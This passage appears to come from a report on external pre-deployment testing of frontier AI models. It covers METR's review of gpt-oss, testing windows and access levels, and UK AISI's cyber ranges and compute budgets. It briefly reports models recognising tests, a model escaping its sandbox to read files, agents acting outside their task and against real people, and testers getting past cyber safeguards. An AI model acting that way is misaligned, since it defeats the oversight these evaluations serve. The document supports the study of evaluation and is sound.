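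The most important disagreement was over what would count as High. METR asked OpenAI to set clear criteria and justify them. OpenAI lists this recommendation as implemented because it clarified its text and explained why it kept ProtocolQA, but METR considers it only partly addressed. OpenAI had told METR that it decides through "a holistic process" that weighs test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the issue again, OpenAI said it had preregistered internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them, its reasoning for them or how it had registered them. METR could therefore check whether OpenAI had tried hard enough to raise the model's scores, but not what score would have changed OpenAI's decision.

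One of the recommendations OpenAI refused was to drop ProtocolQA from the threshold assessment because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI answered that the test gave a safety signal no other test provided, that removing it would leave a major gap, and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release. Its case for keeping the test is plausible, since finding an error in a procedure is different from recalling facts about it. But ProtocolQA was also the one established test on which experts still beat o3, so keeping it preserved a main piece of evidence for the conclusion that gpt-oss was below High. This is less worrying because o3 also fell below the expert threshold on TroubleshootingBench.

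OpenAI also declined to apply best-of-N, which keeps the best of several answers, to every test. It had already tried similar methods on some tests and expected little gain from rerunning the rest. The published results partly support that expectation, since none of the extra methods in the hacking study added more than four percentage points. Even so, Wallace and colleagues list simple harnesses as a limitation of their study and include best-of-N among the methods that might have raised the scores.

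The third proposal OpenAI rejected came from a reviewer who wanted to measure how much an open model could help people who combine models, by answering the questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models already answered nearly all its harmless stand-in tasks, so the comparison would reveal little about real malicious requests. This is a weakness in the tests as well as in the proposal, because most of the biology questions were such stand-ins.

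OpenAI did not act on 11 recommendations, but it publicly gave reasons for refusing only three, all urgent, in the model card. It told METR privately why it had turned down METR's own recommendations.

### What METR published

METR published its account of the review on October 23, 2025, 11 weeks after the release of gpt-oss. It judged that OpenAI had fully implemented five of METR's six urgent recommendations and at least partly addressed the sixth. METR's table shows eight of all 17 recommendations as implemented, including five of the seven on elicitation but only two of the six on additional tests.

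METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It reports that the approval process did not change its conclusions but led to one material edit. METR had mentioned differences between the draft and the published paper when discussing the criteria for High. OpenAI asked it to remove the reference because the company treats unreleased drafts as confidential. Readers therefore know that the two versions differed in some way relevant to the main disagreement, but not how. METR deserves credit for disclosing the edit, which outsiders could not otherwise have known about.

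### How much a methodology review can establish

The review let outsiders examine an experiment they were unlikely to run themselves, early enough to improve it. Reviewers can spot weak training data, a missing test or a confused threat model from documents, and the changes to ProtocolQA suggest that they did. They are less able to find a fault in the training run or an unfavourable result that the developer left out. METR checked the follow-up by reading the published paper, so when it judged that OpenAI had implemented a recommendation, it relied largely on OpenAI's own description of the work.

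Direct tests like SecureBio's fill part of this gap. But if OpenAI had trained the model badly, SecureBio would have measured that model accurately and still underestimated what a better attacker could achieve. Outsiders with enough money can attempt the training themselves once the developer publishes the weights, but by then the developer cannot reverse the release.

The review changed the experiments and the wording of the paper. There is no public sign that it changed the threshold decision or the release, and the rules excluded the release decision from the review. METR has since reviewed Anthropic's risk reports in a similar way.

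### Open-weight releases since gpt-oss

No later open-weight release, up to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, appears to have had a comparable review. The nearest case is UK AISI and CAISI's government test of its predecessor, Kimi K3. They published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on July 23, 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The two institutes ran their own tests, so they depended less on the developer than METR had. But they tested the model as hosted and did not retrain it, so they didn't measure the worst case. The hosting arrangements also limited them to a selection of their tests.

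Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and measured the effect itself. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company used an internal test in which the model had three attempts to write an attack on each recently disclosed flaw. A version trained with the hacking material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the release version solved 81.0%. Kimi K3 scored 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Maier notes that outsiders can't check a comparison on an internal benchmark.

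Moonshot defended the release by pointing out that closed models available for at least three months were still ahead. OpenAI had also made a comparative argument, but it compared gpt-oss with other open models and also tested it against a fixed threshold. Wallace and colleagues had warned that a series of open releases could reach High or Critical levels even if no single release was a clear leap. The rise from Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro was sizeable and took about three months.

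The 90.5% figure is probably a better guide to the worst case than 81.0%, because an attacker can try to train the missing skills back in. But it isn't an upper limit, because Moonshot made the 90.5% version by leaving security material in a general training mix, whereas OpenAI had trained gpt-oss specifically to hack.

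## Access and testing time: Claude Opus 4.6 and the models around it

The gpt-oss reviewers commented on experiments that OpenAI had run, but most outside testers run their own experiments on an unreleased model and have to finish before launch. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, after UK AISI, CAISI and Apollo Research had examined it. Apollo decided it had learned too little to give an assessment.

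### What the three testers could report

Apollo received an early checkpoint on January 24 and another on January 26, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6. Anthropic gives durations but no dates for testing by the two government institutes, AISI and CAISI. AISI tested an early snapshot over three working days. CAISI had one week for biology and one week for hacking, which may have been the same week.

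AISI's published findings cover whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research if Anthropic used it for that work internally, which is a question about the model's tendencies rather than its capabilities. AISI found no sabotage. It also found that Opus 4.6 refused safety research tasks less often than its predecessors did, in 26% of interactions compared with 60% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5.

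AISI's results on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, are harder to interpret. Opus 4.6 mentioned that it might be in a test in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for each of the older models. But when AISI asked it which of two conversations was a test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5. AISI warned that Opus 4.6 might behave differently if it had a real opportunity for sabotage, and acknowledged that the tests covered only a limited number of scenarios.

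CAISI worked with other parts of the US government. It gave the model hundreds of hacking challenges to solve alone and had it assist security specialists with real tasks. This used tens of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and some sessions ran over several days. The testing uncovered previously unknown flaws in real software, which CAISI planned to report to the software's maintainers. A week was enough for this because each confirmed flaw is proof of what the model can do. In biology, CAISI examined whether the model could give experts accurate protocols and workable ideas, but Anthropic published no result.

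Apollo saw no egregious misalignment in its preliminary tests, but the model's outputs often included remarks that it might be in a test. Good behaviour under those conditions is little evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it expected to need substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. Apollo and Anthropic wrote in their summary that the testing should not be counted as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Anthropic released the model ten days after Apollo received the second checkpoint.

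Apollo's refusal kept readers from mistaking a few days of uneventful testing for a clean result, but it did not delay the release. It also left unexplained why Apollo had often seen the model mention tests when AISI rarely had. The two may have used different scenarios or different snapshots of the model. More time would have helped explain the difference, though perhaps not fully, since evaluators have no settled method for testing a model that recognises their tests.

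Anthropic's staff, also working "under time pressure", used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for the model's own evaluations and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model could exploit such a role.

Time limits may also have affected one of Anthropic's biology results. In a trial in which PhD-level experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, those using Opus 4.6 scored 0.52 on average, compared with 0.61 for those using Opus 4.5 in an earlier round. The Opus 4.6 group had three days, one fewer than the Opus 4.5 group. Anthropic notes that this may explain some of the difference, yet it cited the lower score as one reason for judging the model below its higher biology threshold.

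### How long other testers have had

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists testing times that developers and evaluators have published. Claude Opus 4.6 researched the list and miclchen spot-checked it, so its entries warrant some caution, though most quote the original reports. The table combines this list with Anthropic's account of Opus 4.6 and a report by METR (2026) on Claude Mythos 5.1.

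| Model and release | Tester | Published time | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Access until testing ended |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Access |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | Most of the work |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) | Work |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | Work, starting 4 weeks before release |
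| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week | Access |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Work |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week | Window, with at least 2–3 days of red teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Work |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week each for biology and hacking | Window |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Work on two checkpoints |
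| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | Access |

These figures measure different things. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, and sent preliminary results on August 1. OpenAI released the model on August 7. There were 20 business days from the first checkpoint to the day before release, but METR's evaluation took three weeks. Evaluators may also spend part of their access period waiting for a working connection or a newer checkpoint. Apollo is missing from the table because Anthropic published only when Apollo's access to Opus 4.6 began.

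The list has too many gaps to show a typical testing window, because many developers have never published theirs. AISI had eight days to test Opus 4.5 but only three working days to test Opus 4.6, while CAISI had one week for each.

METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave it scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made a staff member available for interview. METR based its assessment mainly on this material and on what it knew of earlier models, and ran only a few tests of its own. This made better use of the short time, but it also made METR's conclusions depend more on Anthropic's measurements.

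AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 before release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic declined to submit the model to AISI but gave access to similar American organisations. The United States had temporarily barred foreign users from two earlier Anthropic models in June, but this is at best a partial explanation. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that AISI had been allowed to test Mythos 5 despite restrictions on that model. Anthropic had also paused some external cyber evaluations after an incident in testing.

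AISI still has access to some models. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* describes AISI's and Apollo's results on Astra, which was also released in September 2026. AISI found that Astra sometimes took actions outside its assigned task, including simulated attacks on a software supply chain, even when the limits were explicit.

### Three kinds of access

A tester with plenty of time can still miss a dangerous ability if the developer provides only a chat window. Charnock and colleagues therefore treat access to the model, information about it, and testing time separately.

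Evaluators can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs. Charnock and colleagues count access to helpful-only versions and the model's written reasoning as black-box, because neither exposes the model's internal workings. Grey-box access adds a limited view of those workings, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and lets the evaluator train the model on their own data. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect and change the model's internal activity.

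Information covers the training data, the developer's deployment plans, its own test results, and its safeguards. A developer can disclose a little or a lot of each. For example, it might only assure an evaluator that its internal results don't contradict the outside findings, or hand over the full reports and transcripts.

Charnock and colleagues combine these into three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3:

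| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with several checkpoints, a helpful-only version, written reasoning, and filters on or off | System prompt, broad topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | AL1 plus extra training, control over how the model picks words, next-word probabilities, and filter responses | AL1 plus tool settings and a detailed account of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days |
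| AL3 | AL2 plus full access to internal activity and to the filters | AL2 plus full internal reports, transcripts and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

The access level limits what evaluators can conclude from a failed task. At AL1, an evaluator can show that a helpful-only model fails even with good prompts and tools, but modest extra training might still bring the ability out. At AL2, the evaluator can do that training, so a failure afterwards is better evidence of a real limit. At AL3, the evaluator can also alter the model's internal activity to look for abilities it is hiding, which is a stronger check for sandbagging. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the evidence for AL3's advantages comes from open models.

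Testing time is the least developed part of the scheme. Charnock and colleagues' table gives AL1 and AL2 the same minimum of 20 business days, yet they describe AL1's time as too short to rerun tests or design new ones. The levels are more useful for comparing access and information.

METR's test of GPT-5 comes close to AL1. METR could read the model's reasoning, and OpenAI assured METR that its findings didn't contradict OpenAI's own. But METR worked for three weeks, about a week less than AL1 calls for.

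Access to Opus 4.6 was more lopsided. Anthropic promised AISI and CAISI a minimally redacted copy of its capabilities report, the document behind its threshold decision. Charnock and colleagues reserve full internal reports for AL3. But AISI's three days and a one-week window at CAISI were both well below the AL1 minimum. Anthropic wrote that the institutes "will" receive the report, so it probably reached them too late to guide their tests.

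Deeper access can partly make up for a short testing period. For example, an evaluator who can see the probability a model assigns to each answer of a multiple-choice question can learn how often it picks the right one by asking once, instead of perhaps a hundred times, provided the model answers without reasoning first. Seeing probabilities helps less when a task takes hundreds of steps. More information can also save time by showing evaluators where to look, but if the testing period is very short, they may not have time to read it.

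### What evaluators do with 20 business days

The AL1 minimum comes from the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum on minimum conditions for outside evaluations, is narrower: in the wording miclchen quotes, at least 20 business days are "often necessary" to assess substantially novel systems. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1, with its 20 days, even for minor updates, so their suggestion would cover Opus 4.6 even if its developer argued that it was only an update to a model released ten weeks earlier.

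AISI tested Opus 4.6 for 15% of that time, and METR had half of that time to test Mythos 5.1. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 days.

Suppose an evaluator receives a model on Monday morning and runs an existing set of tasks overnight. On Tuesday the staff read the transcripts and find that a fifth of the failures came from a crashed tool, so they fix it and rerun those tasks. On Wednesday they find that the model stopped early on the longest tasks because the harness gave it no way to save notes. After three working days, the evaluator has only just begun elicitation.

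The staff might spend the second week on better prompts and a harness suited to the new model, and the third on new tasks to replace those that were too easy for it. In the fourth, they could repeat the important tests often enough to trust the numbers, check surprising successes for cheating, and write up the results. Larger token budgets make each run longer. Charnock and colleagues judge that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, build custom harnesses or rerun failed tests. Apollo needed to develop new experiments for Opus 4.6, the kind of work a short window rules out.

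The figure of 20 days looks like a practical judgement about workload rather than a measured optimum, and it means little without the number of staff. Two people can do 40 person-days of work in 20 working days, while 20 people can do 100 in a single week. But adding staff can't remove all the waiting, because testers have to read the results of one run before planning the next.

### Why developers hold back

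A developer that gives outsiders access to a model risks leaking secrets and enabling misuse. Researchers have shown that next-word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture, and white-box access could expose more. Evaluators who work for several developers may also carry know-how from one to another. A helpful-only version could help a malicious evaluator carry out an attack.

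The model itself can be a security problem. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. OpenAI tightened its own controls while developing Astra, and the measures listed in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) include encrypted checkpoints and stricter access rules.

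The model also changes during a long testing window, so after 20 business days outside testers may be describing a version that differs from the one released. Anthropic found that different snapshots of Opus 4.6 were strongest in different areas, so its final capability assessment used the highest score from any of them. An outside team with only one snapshot can't do this and may get a weak one.

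Longer testing also takes more of the developer's staff time for support and supervision, and competitors may release first. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only 73 days after Opus 4.5, and four weeks of outside testing would have taken up 38% of that interval. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi treats this pace as the problem, objecting that outside testers had only days, which was "not enough time", but still thinks a properly tested Opus 4.6 would probably have been fine to release.

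### Proposals for secure access

Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can control most of the security risk. Evaluators can use many grey-box and some white-box tools through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Accounts can expire automatically, and logs can record who opened what. Evaluators can read the most sensitive documents on site. A dedicated contact and standard terms would reduce the burden on the developer's staff.

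They consider AL2 "clearly within reach", and it has some precedent. OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI several versions of their safeguard filters, along with the filters' scores and known weaknesses. More ambitious tools would let outsiders study a model without either side revealing its secrets, but these are still too slow and cumbersome for routine use at this scale.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, set up a task force on the same problem. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) presents the task force's proposals, which draw on 39 experts and three workshops that included staff from AI developers. Google, itself a developer, supported the project. The proposals cover testing of closed models by companies or independent researchers, so they seem to leave out government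 institutes such as AISI and CAISI.

The task force identified seven risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- tampering with the model
- defeat of its safeguards
- accidental exposure of secrets
- stolen login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

Hurel and colleagues rate how serious each risk is for six types of access, from simple queries to the model's internals, its training data and the computers it runs on. They match the risks with technical, procedural and contractual protections, and assign each protection to the developer, the evaluator or both. This framework would make it easier to challenge a developer's refusal to give access. For instance, a developer worried about theft would have much more reason to withhold the weights than its test reports.

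Hurel and colleagues also want developers and evaluators to agree on common terms and access tiers, adopt shared security standards, and revise them as threats change. Common terms are needed because a promise of "white-box access" could mean two different things. Hurel and colleagues count training data and development documents as part of white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues treat them as information that a developer can share at any depth of access.

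Better security doesn't by itself give evaluators more time, and setting it up may take up some of the time they have. Developers could avoid part of the delay by giving outside evaluators an early snapshot, then letting them recheck the main results on the final model. AISI did something like this with Opus 4.6, confirming after its testing that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final version.

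External testing can also start early for newer models. METR (2026) had written up its observations on an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 by September 23, almost seven weeks before the release that Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, so a capability test of one also provides evidence about the other. METR judged the snapshot a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. The released model may have been even stronger, since Anthropic had time to improve it before release.

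## UK AISI's cyber tests and the effect of computing budget

Even with good access and enough time, an evaluator must decide how much computation to allow for each attempt at a task. UK AISI has measured how much this decision changes the results of its hacking tests. A small budget can make a model appear unable to do a task that it sometimes completes with a larger one.

UK AISI is a directorate of the British government's science and technology department. It tests unreleased models by agreement with the companies that make them, so Anthropic could decline to submit Mythos 5.1. In an early post on its methods, AISI described its evaluation team as one of the largest in the world and led by researchers. It divides staff into groups that see only what their role requires, and gives code names to each company and each round of testing. Specialists write the marking schemes and probe models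 by hand. AISI wants developers to guarantee that they won't record its test questions, because a company that kept them could train models on them.

AISI designs and approves its experiments, and drafts the report, before it receives a model. It planned to start with automated tests, which take a few days, and to follow any surprising result with a week or two of manual elicitation. The most worrying cases would get several weeks of expert work. AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which was enough for the first stage at most.

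### Single tasks and whole networks

AISI has 96 narrow hacking tasks, most of them similar to capture-the-flag challenges. Each tests a specific skill, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code. The easiest suit a technical person who knows little about security, such as a data analyst. The hardest usually require at least ten years' experience.

A real attack requires many such skills in sequence, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into without human help. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a range called "The Last Ones", a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must steal data from a protected database, which requires finding weaknesses, stealing login details, and moving from machine to machine.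 AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, although its earlier research paper estimated 14.

The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. AISI reports how many attempts reach the end and how many steps the model completes on average, so the results include partial progress. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

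*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a simple harness for The Last Ones. The model alternates between reasoning and acting, using a standard collection of hacking tools. The harness also condenses the history of a long run, a technique called compaction, so that the model can keep working when the full record no longer fits in its memory.

Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company network because nobody is defending them, they lack defensive software, and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm.

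### Results for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it only to selected organisations to help secure their software. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the cyber test The Last Ones. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer Mythos Preview checkpoint and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each attempt had a budget of up to 100 million tokens.

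| Model | The Last Ones: attempts that reached the end | Average steps out of 32 | Cooling Tower: attempts that reached the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | None |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 22 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | Not stated | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 of 10 (OpenAI) or 3 of 10 (AISI) | Not stated | None |

The two figures for GPT-5.5 come from OpenAI's system card and AISI's later post. The post doesn't explain the difference, but AISI may have run a second set of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 20% has about a 27% chance of finishing exactly once in ten attempts and about a 20% chance of finishing exactly three times, so both results could easily come from the same model.

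Ten attempts are also too few to show that the newer Mythos checkpoint was better at The Last Ones. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance would produce a gap of 3 against 6 or larger more than a third of the time. The success on Cooling Tower is further evidence of an improvement. The first checkpoint had got stuck in the office part of that network, before its skill with industrial equipment could be tested.

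On the expert-level narrow tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts with a budget of 50 million tokens. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 66.7% of attempts (margin of error about 16 percentage points). OpenAI reports that, given five attempts at each task, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of them at least once (margin of error about 13 points). AISI judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model overall on its narrow tasks, though the model's lead was within the margin of error.

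AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could autonomously attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks.

### What ten times the budget buys

AISI's research paper on the two ranges, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. The person running the model needed no special skill to get this improvement.

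The 59% appears to be a relative gain in steps completed. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps of The Last Ones at 10 million tokens, and 59% more would be 15.6, which matches the 16 that AISI later reported at 100 million. The paper found that progress rises in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the budget, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of steps. For Opus 4.6, with a budget of T million tokens, the two averages give approximately:

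steps = 9.8 + 6.2 × log₁₀(T / 10)

Doubling the budget therefore adds about 1.9 steps. If the line continued beyond the tested range, Opus 4.6 would average about 22 steps at a billion tokens, the same as the first Mythos Preview checkpoint reached with 100 million. This extrapolates from only two points, but it suggests that an attacker with an older model might partly close the gap with a newer one by using more tokens.

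The budget has a larger effect on complete attacks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no completions for any model, including Mythos Preview, and might have concluded that models could not yet carry out autonomous attacks on company networks.

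A score measured while the curve is still rising is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, because some runs would have gone further with a larger computing budget. If the curve has flattened, the score is closer to the model's limit, although a better harness could still raise it.

AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A task that would take the person an hour requires millions of tokens, and one that would take a week requires billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those usually matter most for a capability threshold.

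AISI's time horizon estimates show the size of this distortion. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes at a given success rate, here 80%. For the best models in mid-2026, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about two hours to 14. The longest task in AISI's suite in May was 12 hours, so the higher figure is probably an extrapolation. The larger budget also made the past year's progress look about 60% faster, because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

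AISI used the lower limit because it makes new results comparable with old ones, and because without it the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The lower limit is sensible for tracking a trend, but someone deciding whether a model is safe to release needs the higher-budget figure.

A larger computing budget doesn't improve results on every test. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where a model can check its own work, as when it runs an attack program and sees whether the attack succeeds. A larger budget may therefore make less difference to biological advice, where a model can't run the experiment to check its answer.

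### Why cost per success is often the better figure

A 10% success rate can still be a concern if ten attempts cost little. Irregular, which worked with AISI on *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, proposed reporting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. If every attempt costs c and a share p succeed, this equals c / p.

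A full 100-million-token run of The Last Ones cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. If another model cost the same per run, each completed attack would cost about $283 on average at a success rate of three in ten, and $850 at one in ten. Either price would be trivial for a criminal group hoping to steal a company's data.

Cost per success also helps evaluators choose a budget. Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of attempts at 50 million tokens, costing $42.50 each, and in 30% at 100 million, costing $85. The larger budget gives the higher success rate, but each success costs $283 on average instead of $213. In their difficult tasks, AISI and Irregular found that cost per success is high at small budgets because almost no attempts succeed, falls as successes appear, and rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. An attacker who can try repeatedly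 would choose the budget with the lowest cost per success, while an evaluator looking for the limit of the model's ability would choose a larger one.

Cost per success has its own weaknesses. It is imprecise when estimated from a small sample. Three successes in ten are compatible with true success rates from about 7% to 65%, so at $85 a run, the cost per success could be anywhere from $130 to almost $1,300. The measure is also undefined when every attempt fails, and it leaves out the risk of detection on a live network.

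### The harness and OpenAI's advice to evaluators

A large computing budget is wasted if the harness can't use it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 29, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, but gives no figure for the improvement. Compaction helps because a model that loses track of which passwords it has already stolen will use its remaining tokens looking for them again. AISI's harness for The Last Ones already had compaction, so its results don't suffer from this fault.

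OpenAI recommends choosing the harness to suit the claim under test:

| Claim | Recommended test |
|---|---|
| The model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible setup and budget that a capable user would have |
| One model is better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget for both, with a shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance |
| The safeguards are good enough | The strongest credible attack by the kind of attacker in question, within a stated budget |

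Many misleading results come from using a test designed for one of these claims to support another. AISI's 2.5-million-token limit and simple harness suit comparisons between models, but the scores would be poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. OpenAI also asks evaluators to report the budget, include the expected cost per success where they can, and call a result a lower bound if performance was still improving. If the harness or budget prevented a model from doing something it could otherwise do, OpenAI regards the test as a failed measurement. This demanding standard applies equally to OpenAI's own tests.

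OpenAI has also asked outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. This mostly improves accuracy, because many users work through Codex and an evaluator with only a week would struggle to build anything as good. If a model scores lower in a bare harness than in Codex, the evaluator knows that the lower score understates the model's capabilities.

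The request poses more of a problem for independence. If Codex handles some kind of task badly, OpenAI's staff and the outside panel will both miss the same ability, and their agreement will look like confirmation. OpenAI also gives evaluators advice on elicitation, which could lead them to repeat what the company has already tried. But OpenAI describes Codex as a floor, so evaluators can also use their own harness and publish both scores. A higher score with their own harness would reveal the kind of under-elicitation that outside testing is meant to catch. The risk of missing an ability is greatest when evaluators have time to run only one of the two harnesses.

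OpenAI suggests the command-line version of Codex, whose code is public, as a possible shared harness for comparing different companies' models. Because OpenAI develops Codex for its own models, the tool could favour them over a competitor's, so the comparison would be more convincing with a second harness from someone else.

### Was Mythos Preview as capable as Anthropic claimed?

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. In cybersecurity, it claimed a leap both in finding software flaws and in developing exploits, which are working attacks that use those flaws. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 scored about as well on several hacking tests, and that GPT-5.5's release had caused no catastrophe.

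The research group Epoch AI examined the dispute in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months).

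Epoch AI attributed part of the disagreement to differences between checkpoints of Mythos Preview. An early version was close to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one in April. According to Epoch AI, the stronger version was the newer checkpoint that AISI reported on in May. If so, AISI's first published results described a weaker model than the one already in use. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also both scored near the maximum on several benchmarks in the early comparisons, which hid the difference between them.

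The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones on that budget. In curl, a widely used data-transfer program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Several AI tools had already scanned curl. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

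Anthropic, AISI and Epoch AI agree that Mythos Preview was a large advance in carrying out attacks. Their assessments are not fully independent, because Epoch AI's index includes AISI's results and an Anthropic benchmark. Anthropic's claim about finding flaws has weaker outside support. AISI's ranges can't settle it because they rely on common weaknesses, such as unpatched software and reused passwords, which a model can exploit without being able to find a new flaw in well-tested code.

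### A hardened network, and OpenAI's response

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network follows many recommended security practices, and its builders did not plant a way in. In August 2026, while this newer generation of tests was under way, AISI reported that AI agents in one cyber evaluation had gone outside their task and acted against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI resumed most of its testing around October 1, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring.

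AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reported that both OpenAI models broke into the hardened network in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time per success | Median cost per success |
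|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Success rates don't distinguish GPT-6.2 Astra from its predecessor, but Astra needed about two-fifths of the money and a little over a third of the time. Short testing windows matter more as tasks grow longer. AISI tested Astra over four days, from November 10 to 13, and a typical run by a model as slow as its predecessor would have taken almost half of that time.

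AISI considered the results consistent with OpenAI's judgement that both models had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI defines that threshold partly as the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Results from one simulated network are good evidence of that ability, but weaker evidence for the other part of the definition, which concerns unknown flaws in many real systems. OpenAI had already announced both ratings when AISI published, so there is no public sign that AISI's results changed either of them.

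AISI had a more visible effect on safeguards. Its experts got past GPT-5.5's cyber protections before release, and OpenAI made several updates in response, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

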